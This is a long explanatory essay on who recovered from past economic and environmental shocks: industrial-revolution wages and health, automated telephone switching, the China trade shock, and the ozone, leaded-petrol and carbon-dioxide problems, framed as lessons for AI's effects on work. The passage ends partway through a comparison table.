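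Most records give a labourer's pay per day, and historians had usually multiplied it by 250 to estimate his yearly income, without knowing how many days anyone worked. In *Unreal wages?* (2018), Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf instead collected 6,800 payments to unskilled men hired by the year, and added the value of the board and lodging that usually came with the job. The resulting incomes for the industrial revolution are noticeably higher than the earlier estimates. Comparing them with daily rates suggests that a labourer was by then working well over 300 days a year.

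So earnings may have risen largely because people worked more days. A man paid 20 pence a day earns 5,000 pence in 250 days and 6,200 in 310, a rise of 24% with no increase in his daily rate. Humphries and Weisdorf say that any gains probably required people to work more days a year, and they do not know whether people chose this or had no alternative. A weakness of their method is that it assumes workers could move freely between daily and yearly jobs, so that both paid about the same over a year, and treats farm workers as typical of everyone.

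The most serious challenge to Allen concerns how national income was divided. Crafts argues that labour's share should be calculated by dividing wages by the prices of what Britain produced, rather than the prices of what workers bought. The two sets of prices moved differently because British factories were making ever cheaper cloth, much of it for export, so a weekly wage rose much faster measured in cotton cloth than in bread. With the correction, labour's share was 55.8% in 1800 and 59.2% in 1840, whereas Allen has it falling to 49%. Profits still took a growing share, but at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 21.8% of national income in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860.

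On these figures, the main problem was that there was little growth to share. Between 1770 and 1820, a period of famous inventions, output per worker rose by only 16% and workers' purchasing power by 12%. Even this was an improvement on the past, when, by Crafts's estimate, population growth as fast as Britain's would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

Crafts seems to have the stronger case on income shares, because he had price data that did not exist when Allen wrote. That weakens Allen's mechanism, which depends on a large shift of income from workers to owners. It makes much less difference to the bleak account of living standards. Even Clark's 46.5% increase is less than two-thirds of a percent a year, and Allen finds that using Clark's prices makes his pause milder but does not eliminate it. Crafts calls it misguided to look to this period for a traumatic shock to the labour market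 as a whole, but he accepts that mechanisation devastated some groups, especially the handloom weavers.

### Towns, children and health

Wage series also leave out living conditions in the towns where people had to live to earn those wages. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and in parts of the city 7,095 people shared 33 privies. Brown (2009), in *The Condition of England and the Standard of Living*, found from data for 1835 that power-loom weavers needed substantial extra pay to accept the towns' high rents and poor sanitation. Part of factory workers' higher wages therefore compensated them for worse living conditions, and adjusting for this lowers the estimated growth in earnings.

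Life expectancy in England and Wales rose between about 1760 and 1820, helped by smallpox inoculation and later vaccination, then hardly changed until the 1870s. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argued that in the largest towns it fell to 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. Szreter attributed the fall to town governments that would not spend ratepayers' money on housing, vaccination and basic public works.

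Romola Davenport, in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (2020), doubts that there was a crisis peculiar to industrial towns. The estimate for the 1830s comes from Glasgow alone, and the one for the 1840s from Liverpool and Manchester. Davenport finds good evidence that more children aged one to four died from about 1830 to 1870, but in the countryside as well as in towns, and in other countries too. The timing fits a more dangerous form of scarlet fever better than bad drains. Szreter and Mooney disputed this, and Davenport answered them in *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*.

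Both sides agree that towns were deadlier than villages, a difference that historians call the urban penalty. This penalty was much older than the factories. Londoners in the early and middle eighteenth century had a life expectancy of perhaps 18 to 22 years, well below even the worst estimates for Victorian Manchester. Industrialisation did harm mainly by moving far more people into towns before anyone had made towns safe. By 1851 more than half the population lived in settlements of at least 2,500 people, and life expectancy in towns did not catch up with the countryside until the 1930s.

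Adult height is another clue, because hungry or sick children grow into shorter adults. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory studied military recruits in *Height, Health and History* (1990) and found that average height fell among men born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century. The fall could reflect a change in who enlisted rather than hardship, because the army took volunteers. If better jobs drew taller and healthier men away from enlisting, recruits would get shorter even if the population did not.

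The evidence on child labour is clearer. Humphries has documented that it rose sharply among children born between 1791 and 1850, especially in factories and mines. Women and children made up most of the early factory workforce. The historian Emma Griffin adds that a father's higher wage did not always reach his family, and that hunger was common in industrial districts as well as rural ones.

### What ended the bad period

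Different harms ended at different times, which helps in deciding between the explanations. Most historians agree that real wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s, when working men still had little political power. The Reform Act of 1832 left most of them without a vote, and Parliament did not enfranchise large numbers of working men in the towns until 1867. Trade unions were no longer banned outright after 1824, but they had no secure legal standing until 1871. The vote and legal security for unions may have helped wages keep rising, but they came too late to have started the rise.

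Technology and investment fit the timing of the recovery better. Allen credits capital accumulation. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the kind of technology that came next. The power loom mostly replaced people, whereas railways and heavy industry also created new kinds of work, and manufacturers began hiring more people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical jobs. They say such work became widespread after about 1850, and they think shared prosperity also required stronger unions and a wider franchise. On this view the recovery was not guaranteed, because employers and inventors could have kept replacing workers without creating much new work for them.

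Other writers attribute more to luck. War and bad harvests had made food expensive, the Corn Laws kept out cheap foreign grain until 1846, and after 1870 American wheat brought prices down. Allen accepts that these factors mattered, but his model produces both the pause and the recovery without them.

The case that factory law improved conditions is strongest for children. An 1833 act barred children under nine from most textile mills and appointed inspectors to enforce the ban, and an 1842 act barred boys under ten, and all women and girls, from working underground. Rising wages presumably helped too, since families with more money had less need of a young child's earnings. But higher wages alone would not have stopped mill owners from hiring children whose families were still poor.

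Deaths in towns fell later, and much of the fall was due to better sanitation. The death rate dropped from 22 per 1,000 people in 1851 to 18 in 1900, while town councils' debt for water, sewers, streets and other works rose more than eightfold. *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline 1861–1900* (Chapman, 2017) compares several hundred districts to see whether those that invested more had fewer deaths. Hull and Sunderland had similar life expectancy in the 1860s. By the 1890s Hull was spending £6.60 per person a year on sanitary works and Sunderland £3.20, and people in Hull were living three years longer.

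Using the simpler of two methods, Jonathan Chapman attributes 22 to 25% of the fall in urban deaths to this spending. This probably understates the effect, because unhealthy towns had more reason to build. His second method, which uses each town's investment in the previous decade to predict its current level, gives up to 60%. That figure assumes that earlier investment affected later deaths only through current investment, but a town with a competent council in 1870 may well have had other advantages in 1880. Some of the remaining fall probably came from better food, and so from higher wages. The physician Thomas McKeown thought better food was the main cause.

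The recovery in health therefore depended on political decisions, unlike the first rise in wages. Richer towns could afford sewers, but their councils had to vote to borrow the money, and some borrowed far more than others.

### What did not recover

Handloom weaving was nearly extinct by 1862, but the employment table does not record what became of the weavers. Some must have found work in the factories, which were expanding quickly by then, and others died or grew too old to work. A man who took up the loom at twenty in 1800, near the height of the boom, was fifty in 1830, when his trade paid less than a third of what it had at its best and few employers wanted him. He had little time left to benefit when wages in general began a long rise, but his grandchildren did benefit.

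The weavers also lost a way of living that wage data do not measure. E. P. Thompson, the historian of the English working class, described households in which children wound bobbins, adults took turns at the loom, and the family could talk, sing and eat together when they chose. Much of the work was dull and the rooms were crowded, but tens of thousands of weavers accepted near-starvation pay at home when factories paid more, which suggests that some of them valued this way of living highly.

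Some effects of industrialisation may have outlasted everyone who lived through it. *In the Shadow of Coal* (2018), by Martin Obschonka, Michael Stuetzer and colleagues, compared parts of England and Wales by how many people had once worked in coal mining and steam-powered industry. Places where these industries had dominated still had lower life expectancy and higher levels of traits linked to anxiety and depression, even after allowing for historical wealth, education and population density. To check whether heavy industry had simply gone to places that were already troubled, the researchers used the location of coalfields, which depends on geology rather than on the people living there. Most of the pattern remained.

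The cause of the damage is less clear. Generations of hard and dangerous work may have harmed these communities, but so may the steady departure of people with better prospects elsewhere. The closure of most of the mines in the twentieth century was a second shock to the same places. Whatever the cause, they did not fully share in the national recovery.

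## Telephone operators and the China shock: economies that adjusted and workers who did not

Researchers know much less about what happened to the handloom weavers than about two later groups, American telephone operators between the world wars and American factory workers who faced Chinese competition after 2001. In both cases employment held up or recovered, but many of those who lost their jobs ended up with worse ones or none.

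Recovery means different things for a place, a cohort and a person. A place recovers when employment there returns to its old level, regardless of who holds the jobs. A cohort, meaning people who reach working age at about the same time, recovers when it does as well as earlier cohorts did at the same age. A person recovers only when they have the work and pay they would have had without the disruption.

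### Replacing the operators, one city at a time

In 1920 an operator connected each telephone call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. According to *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), about 4% of young, white, American-born working women did this job, and the telephone company AT&T recruited almost entirely from that group. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so about one in seven white women born in America around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

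Mechanical switching let callers dial for themselves. AT&T converted its exchanges one by one, and 60% of its telephones had dials by 1940. In a small city, engineers made the change in a few minutes by cutting the wires to the switchboard and connecting the machines.

Similar cities often switched to dial at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. National trends, such as more girls finishing high school, affected both towns, so subtracting the change in Lowell between two censuses from the change in Lawrence removes those trends and leaves an estimate of the effect of the switch. Feigenbaum and Gross made this kind of comparison across 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940.

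The method would give misleading results if AT&T had picked cities where young women could easily find other work. AT&T seems to have automated mainly because switchboards could not keep up as subscribers were added, since each new one needed a possible connection to all the others. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore controlled for each city's population. They also checked that young women's employment had followed similar trends in both sets of cities before the switch.

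### What happened to the existing operators

Women are hard to follow from one census to the next because most changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of Daisy Fay from *The Great Gatsby*, who would appear in the 1930 census as Daisy Buchanan. To follow such women, they used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people build family trees and attach old records to their ancestors. If a user had attached both census entries to the same woman, the researchers could link them.

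The researchers linked about 27,500 operators, roughly 17% of those they looked for, to their census entries ten years later, and weighted the results to make the sample more representative. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

Operators whose city switched to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a fall of about a third. Few found other jobs with the telephone company or at private switchboards. Women who were over 25 at the first census were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, while the effect on younger women was smaller and less certain.

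Those who still worked were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. The census did not ask about pay until 1940, so this measure uses each occupation's typical pay and does not capture whether a woman earned less than usual for her new job.

These averages probably understate the loss to women who had wanted to stay. Most young women of the time left paid work within a few years anyway, usually to marry, so they lost little when their jobs disappeared. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that a year later the telephone company had rehired 18 and other employers had hired 33. Many had been unemployed in between and were now earning less.

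### What happened to the next cohorts

The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80% as soon as a city switched to dial service, and it did not recover. Yet the share of young women in work hardly changed. Among white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, about 40% of whom had jobs, the estimated effect on the employment rate was a rise of 0.03 percentage points.

That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs, which amounted to 0.66% of all the women in this group and is just inside the 95% margin of error. The growth in other jobs is better evidence. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Women in their early twenties more often went into office work, where the pay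 was similar, while teenagers more often became waitresses, which paid less. Employment in these cohorts recovered, but the new jobs were slightly worse for the youngest women.

Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer needed. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might now hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. The researchers found no sign that wages fell, although their data could not rule out a 10% fall. The results did not depend on unemployed women leaving town either, since the populations of these cities kept growing.

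### How economists measured the China shock

The China shock was a change in trade, not technology, but it is a useful comparison because economists have measured its effects unusually well and a worker whose factory closes faces much the same problem whether the cause was a machine or a cheaper import.

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Its share of the manufactured goods that Americans bought rose from 2.0% in 2000 to 7.9% in 2007. Some towns made the same things as China and others did not, which again allows a comparison between places. The areas in these studies are commuting zones, groups of counties where most people both live and work. Each area's exposure is

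exposure = Σⱼ (share of local workers in industry j) × (rise in Chinese imports of j ÷ size of the US market for j)

where Σⱼ means adding up over all industries. Suppose 10% of an area's workers make furniture, and Chinese furniture imports rise by an amount equal to 30% of the American furniture market. Furniture then adds 3 percentage points to that area's exposure. An area with 1% of its workers in furniture gets only 0.3.

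Imports can also rise because American shoppers are buying more or because American factories are failing for reasons unrelated to China. To isolate the increase caused by changes in China, the economists used the growth in China's sales of the same goods to other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. If sales of Chinese furniture rose in all of them, the cause was probably in China.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) applied this method to the years 1990 to 2007 in *The China Syndrome*. They found that rising imports increased unemployment, pushed people out of the labour force and lowered wages in the exposed areas. They conservatively attributed a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment to Chinese competition. Payments for unemployment, disability, retirement and healthcare also rose sharply in those areas. Most economists had expected displaced workers to move to other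 industries or regions, which would have spread the damage thinly.

### Places that recovered without their workers

A later study, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), followed both places and people up to 2019 by combining payroll records from 43 states with census and tax data. The table gives its estimates of the difference between an area of average exposure and one that was one standard deviation more exposed. The first three rows show jobs as a percentage of the area's working-age population in 2000.

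| Effect, in percentage points | 2000–2010 | 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people in work | −1.4 | −1.0 |

By 2019, the manufacturing loss equaled one factory worker in seven. Other jobs more than made up for it, but only after 2010. The share of people in work had not recovered by 2019, although by then the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant.

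Jobs can rise while the share of people in work falls. In an invented town, 1,000 of the 1,250 working-age adults have jobs, 200 of them in a factory. The factory closes, and none of its workers ever works again. Over the next ten years, a hospital and a supermarket create 200 jobs and fill them all with newcomers. Elsewhere in town, a young person replaces each worker who retires.

| | Working-age adults | In work | Share in work | Former factory workers in work |
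|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the closure | 1,250 | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| Just after | 1,250 | 800 | 64% | 0 |
| Ten years later | 1,450 | 1,000 | 69% | 0 |
| Once all 200 have passed 65 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 80% | 0 |

After ten years the town has as many jobs as it had before. The share of working-age residents with a job takes longer to return to normal, and it does so only because the former factory workers have passed working age and are no longer counted.

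The real areas changed in a similar but less extreme way. Autor and colleagues found that people who moved out of local manufacturing accounted for only about 6% of the growth in other jobs. Most of that growth came from people who had been under 18 in 2000 and from immigrants taking their first American job. Women, graduates and US-born Hispanic workers gained most. About 62% of the net increase in jobs was in the lowest third of the national earnings range and 6% in the highest third.

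Part of this growth might have happened without the shock. The working-age population of the exposed areas grew about 5% more than elsewhere, but only about 3% more after the researchers adjusted for earlier population patterns.

The study also tracked people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000. By 2010, those in the more exposed areas were nearly 1 percentage point less likely to have a job than similar workers elsewhere. By 2019 most of that gap had closed, but the workers from the more exposed areas had worse jobs. Many had moved from industries that pay well for a given level of skill to industries that do not, and workers who had started in the lowest-paid third lost more than those at the top. Autor and colleagues conclude that these workers never fully recovered their earnings.

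The 2019 figure also leaves out anyone who had turned 65, which means everyone who was over 45 in 2000.

Few of these workers moved away. They became less likely to take a job in another area, perhaps because they had family nearby, because local housing had become cheaper, or because the places they might have moved to were struggling too.

Consumers across the country could buy the cheaper goods, and in *The China shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson weigh this benefit against the costs of adjustment. But lower prices were little compensation to workers who had lost their jobs making such goods.

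### If many occupations were hit together

One objection to using these cases as a guide to AI is that both shocks were narrow. In a typical small city, about 2% of young women with jobs were telephone operators. Manufacturing provided 14% of private jobs in 2000, and more than 90% of the job losses from Chinese competition fell on the most exposed third of manufacturing. Offices, restaurants, hospitals and schools could still add jobs.

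The telephone study supports this objection. In cities where the first years of the Great Depression were worst, young women's employment did fall after the switch to dial. Employers who were already laying people off had little reason to create new jobs for would-be operators.

The growth needed in the remaining jobs also rises faster than the share of jobs lost. If a share x of all jobs disappears, the remaining jobs must grow by x/(1 − x) to restore the total. Losing 2% of jobs requires the rest to grow by about 2%, losing 20% requires 25% growth, and losing half requires the rest to double.

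A broad shock could also eliminate the jobs that people turned to in these cases. Typing was the best alternative to operating a switchboard, and a machine that replaced typists in the same decade would have removed that option. In the areas exposed to Chinese imports, more than half of the new jobs were in health and education. Autor and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that federal pensions and health insurance for older residents helped pay for these jobs. If so, taxpayers elsewhere supported the recovery, and a shock to the whole country would leave fewer people able to do that.

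A broad technology might create jobs that the dial telephone did not. If it made many goods and services much cheaper, people would have more money to spend on other things, and that spending would create jobs. Dial telephones hardly raised productivity in the rest of the economy. They saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, and AT&T often raised its prices after switching to dial. Neither study can show how many jobs cheaper goods and services would create, because both compare places that were hit harder with places that were hit less, which leaves out any effect that is the same everywhere.

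The switch to automation was sudden in each city but very slow across the country. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes a process that took nearly a century from the invention of the machinery. Later cohorts did well partly because they could choose their training after the change was visible. A schoolgirl in Lowell in 1930 could see that the operators in Lawrence had gone, and learn to type instead. Young people would lose much of that advantage if AI changed many occupations faster than they could train for new ones.

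## Ozone depletion, leaded petrol and carbon dioxide: three pollutants compared

Employers in Victorian Britain, and in the American cities that lost their telephone operators, created new jobs because they expected to profit from them. The profit motive rarely corrects pollution in this way, because a firm that releases a harmful gas usually loses nothing by doing so. The harm therefore tends to continue until somebody makes the firm stop.

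Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), leaded petrol and carbon dioxide were all linked to products that people badly wanted, and all harmed people who had little to do with making or selling them. In each case, companies that profited disputed the evidence. Yet governments agreed to cut CFCs 13 years after the first serious warning, took about fifty years to begin removing lead from petrol, and have still not brought global carbon dioxide emissions down.

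### From a chemical theory to a treaty

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, helped to develop both leaded petrol and, in 1928, CFCs. CFCs were meant as a safe coolant for refrigerators, to replace gases that could poison a family if they leaked. CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and hardly react with anything. Manufacturers soon found other uses for them and for related chemicals. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) mentions air conditioning, firefighting foam and hairspray.

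In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability was dangerous. Since nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, they drift up to the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. There the light is strong enough to split a chlorine atom from the molecule, and the chlorine destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

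ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction with ozone leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, called Molina and Rowland's theory unproven and promised to stop production if good evidence of harm appeared. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but production for refrigerators and foams kept growing. In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. The theory had not predicted such a sudden loss. The next year, Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that icy clouds that form in the Antarctic winter turn chlorine into more reactive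 forms, which attack ozone when sunlight returns in spring.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had published the aircraft measurements that confirmed chlorine's role in the ozone hole. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop production, and governments then tightened the treaty until it banned nearly all use, from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 elsewhere. Every country has joined, and according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Richer countries help poorer ones pay for the change, and in November 2026 the members agreed on a budget of $695 million for the next three years.

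### Why the ozone layer recovers so slowly

Some harms depend on the flow of a pollutant, meaning how much people release in a year, and others on the stock, meaning how much has built up. Burning coal can cause both kinds. The smoke that killed thousands of Londoners in December 1952 cleared within days when the weather changed, but a large part of the carbon dioxide from the same fires is still in the air.

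If S is the stock, E is the amount released each year and τ is the average time the pollutant survives in the atmosphere, then

yearly change in S = E − S/τ

A hypothetical gas with a lifetime of 50 years and a stock of 1,000 tonnes loses 20 tonnes a year to natural processes. If factories release 50 tonnes a year, the stock grows by 30. Halving emissions to 25 tonnes would immediately halve any harm that depends on the rate of emission, but the stock would still grow by 5 tonnes a year. For the same reason, the cuts agreed at Montreal in 1987 would not have stopped chlorine from accumulating, so the later amendments were essential.

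Once emissions stop altogether, the stock declines as

S(t) = S(0) × e^(−t/τ)

CFC-11, used mainly to make foam, has an atmospheric lifetime of about 52 years, and CFC-12, a common refrigerant, about 102. Fifty years after the last release, 38% of the CFC-11 and 61% of the CFC-12 would remain in the atmosphere. Releases also continue well after the ban, because CFCs leak from old refrigerators and insulation. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* describes equipment that can last several decades.

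A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The next year, an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, according to the US ocean and atmosphere agency (NOAA, 2026). Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

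WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 international assessment projected ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue. These dates may already need revising. The executive summary of the next edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

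Scientists have mostly revised their forecasts of ozone recovery for the worse. In 2006 they expected ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine to fall back to their 1980 level by 2049, but by 2022 they had moved that date to 2066, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. The change came partly from better estimates of how long the gases last, and partly from leaking old equipment and a legal exemption.

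The Montreal Protocol lets companies make banned chemicals for use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that 0.5% would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, put the usual loss at 3.6% and found that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. They project that, if this leakage continues, chlorine over the middle latitudes will fall to its 1980 level in 2073 instead of 2066.

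Much of the growth comes from making substitutes. Industry replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Countries agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs too, and world production peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). But chemical companies make some of the replacements for HFCs from carbon tetrachloride, which destroys ozone when it leaks. Reimann and colleagues rank carbon tetrachloride as the largest contributor to the delay. A seven-year delay is small compared with what the treaty achieved, and governments could avoid most of it by holding factory leaks to the original 0.5%.

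### Catching illegal CFC production

The equation for the stock can also expose cheating. A gas with a 50-year lifetime should decline by about 2% a year once emissions stop. If it declines by only 1%, somebody must still be releasing about 1% of the stock each year.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that CFC-11 had been declining much more slowly since 2012. Its emissions had risen by about 30%. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* describes this increase as impossible to explain without new production in breach of the treaty. Air samples from South Korea and Japan indicated that around 60% of the rise came from eastern China, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. The CFC-11 was probably used in insulating foam.

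The estimate of illicit emissions depends on how long CFCs last and how fast old equipment leaks, and *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* explains that neither is known exactly. But neither uncertainty could easily explain a sharp rise after 2012 that was concentrated in one region. China's government then inspected foam makers and shut illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

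The treaty recovered from this breach because researchers had instruments downwind of it. Large parts of the world, especially in the Global South, still have few monitoring stations. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 countries discussed adding more stations and measures against illegal trade, but could not agree on a decision about either.

### The world without the treaty

The best-known estimate of what the treaty prevented is a 2009 simulation by Newman and colleagues, often called the "World Avoided". It modelled an atmosphere in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 about two-thirds. Summer sunlight in a city such as Washington would then burn skin in around five minutes.

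This is too pessimistic as a forecast of what people would have done. It assumes that governments would have done nothing for eighty years while ozone disappeared, when even the first reports of a hole led to a treaty within about two years. More realistically, they would have acted ten or twenty years later. That delay would still have been very harmful, since the amount of CFC-12 in the atmosphere takes about 70 years to fall by half. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated in 2015 that, without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013.

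People could have adapted to ozone loss by wearing hats and staying indoors, but this would not have removed chlorine from the stratosphere. Adaptation therefore does not explain why the ozone layer started to recover.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Midgley found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, the premature burning of fuel that reduces an engine's power. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell it. Lead was well known to be poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers, some of whom had been hallucinating, died after exposure at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey.

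The factory deaths led the US Surgeon General to call a conference in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead from exhausts would poison people so gradually that nearly every car would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on industrial poisons, also objected. Ethyl's Frank Howard called the additive a "gift of God".

A government committee examined 252 men over a few months and found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol. It recommended further publicly funded research, because the effects might take years to appear, but industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, argued that lead occurred naturally in the body and did no harm below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that the levels Kehoe took to be natural were the result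 of widespread contamination. He estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as their distant ancestors.

Lead came out of American petrol partly because it ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers began fitting in the mid-1970s to meet new limits on exhaust gases. Health was the other concern, and evidence of harm to children was growing. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests, although their parents and teachers had noticed no poisoning. The government ordered steep cuts in lead content in 1985, when its analysis found that the benefits would be several times the costs, and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

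Poorer countries took longer to phase out leaded petrol. In 2010 Innospec, the main remaining maker of tetraethyl lead, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to protect its sales. In July 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, 96 years after the Surgeon General's conference.

Exposure from exhaust is mostly a flow, so it fell quickly. Lead leaves the air within days or weeks, and half of what is in the blood is gone after about a month, though bones hold some for decades and roadside soil holds it for longer still. Average blood lead in the United States fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less. Young children averaged 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s and now average less than 1. (Paint, batteries and contaminated food still poison children in many countries.)

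The damage to people who grew up with leaded petrol remains. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points through childhood exposure to lead, or 2.6 per person. They put the average loss at 5.9 points for those born between 1966 and 1970. They used national blood surveys for children born from the 1970s onwards, reconstructed earlier exposure from petrol sales, and converted blood lead levels into IQ loss with a curve from previous studies.

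That total is less precise than it looks. No survey measured lead in toddlers' blood in 1950, and the estimate rests on the assumption that the link between lead and IQ found in other studies was causal and applied to everyone. Some of the lead also came from paint and pipes. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the loss to be trivial.

Treatment has not reversed this injury. In a trial that Walter Rogan and colleagues published in 2001, a drug lowered blood lead in highly exposed toddlers, but their test scores were no better than those of toddlers given a placebo. The reduction was modest and temporary, so the trial does not rule out some benefit from a better treatment, but no such treatment is available today. As in the towns that lost their factories, the average will recover only as the people affected drop out of it.

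### Carbon dioxide

Steam engines and coal fires started the build-up of carbon dioxide long before anyone understood its consequences. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and scientists advising the American president warned of the danger in 1965. In the late 1970s and 1980s, scientists at the oil company Exxon projected about 0.2 °C of warming per decade. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes showed in 2023 that these projections were mostly accurate, though the company had publicly stressed how uncertain the science was.

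Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990. Piers Forster and colleagues estimated that human activity had warmed the planet 1.36 °C by 2024. That year was about 1.55 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century, partly because of natural variation.

Unlike a CFC, carbon dioxide has no single lifetime. Plants and surface water absorb some of it within decades, the deep ocean takes up more over centuries, and the rest remains in the air until slow reactions with rock and sediment remove it. The table compares the formula above with a standard curve for carbon dioxide that Fortunat Joos and colleagues derived from a set of climate models in 2013.

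| Share still in the air after | CFC-11 | CFC-12 | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 38% | 61% | 49% |
| 100 years | 15% | 38% | 41% |
| 1,000 years | almost none | almost none | 24% |

Solomon, who had helped to explain the ozone hole, found with three colleagues in 2009 that the temperature barely falls for at least a thousand years after carbon dioxide emissions stop. At present the ocean absorbs much of the extra heat, which keeps the surface cooler. Once emissions stop, the carbon dioxide concentration slowly falls and the gas traps less heat, but the ocean also warms and absorbs less, so the two effects roughly cancel.

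Later work has mostly supported this. In 2020, Andrew MacDougall and colleagues compared 18 climate models. Fifty years after emissions ended, the models showed an average cooling of 0.07 °C, with individual results ranging from 0.36 °C of cooling to 0.29 °C of further warming. So warming would probably stop within a few decades at most after carbon dioxide emissions ended, but the warming that had already happened would remain. Sea level would keep rising for centuries as ice melted and heat spread into deeper water.

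Warming is irreversible in the sense that what has already happened will last, but most future warming depends on future emissions and so is not inevitable. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimates about 0.45 °C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted. People now emit roughly 42 billion tonnes a year, including from clearing forests, which adds about 0.02 °C. Halving emissions would halve that yearly addition but would not lower the temperature.

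Removing carbon dioxide from the air could, in principle, lower the temperature. If removal cools the planet by as much per tonne as emissions warm it, undoing 0.1 °C would mean taking out about 220 billion tonnes, more than five years of current emissions, and keeping it out. Planting and managing forests removes around 2 billion tonnes a year, and newer methods remove very little, so removal is not yet a practical way to undo the warming.

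Policy has improved the outlook for warming. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the UN climate summit of November 2026, puts expected warming at around 2.6 °C if countries fully carry out their national plans, which they have yet to do. Some projections made before the Paris Agreement of 2015 were above 4 °C.

### Why one problem was reversed early, one late and one not yet

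Four common explanations are whether substitutes existed, how many companies made the product, how visible the harm was, and how much it cost to stop.

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Few at first, then profitable ones | Known from the start | Good for electricity, weaker for some industry and transport |
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | One company dominated early on | Thousands of companies in most countries |
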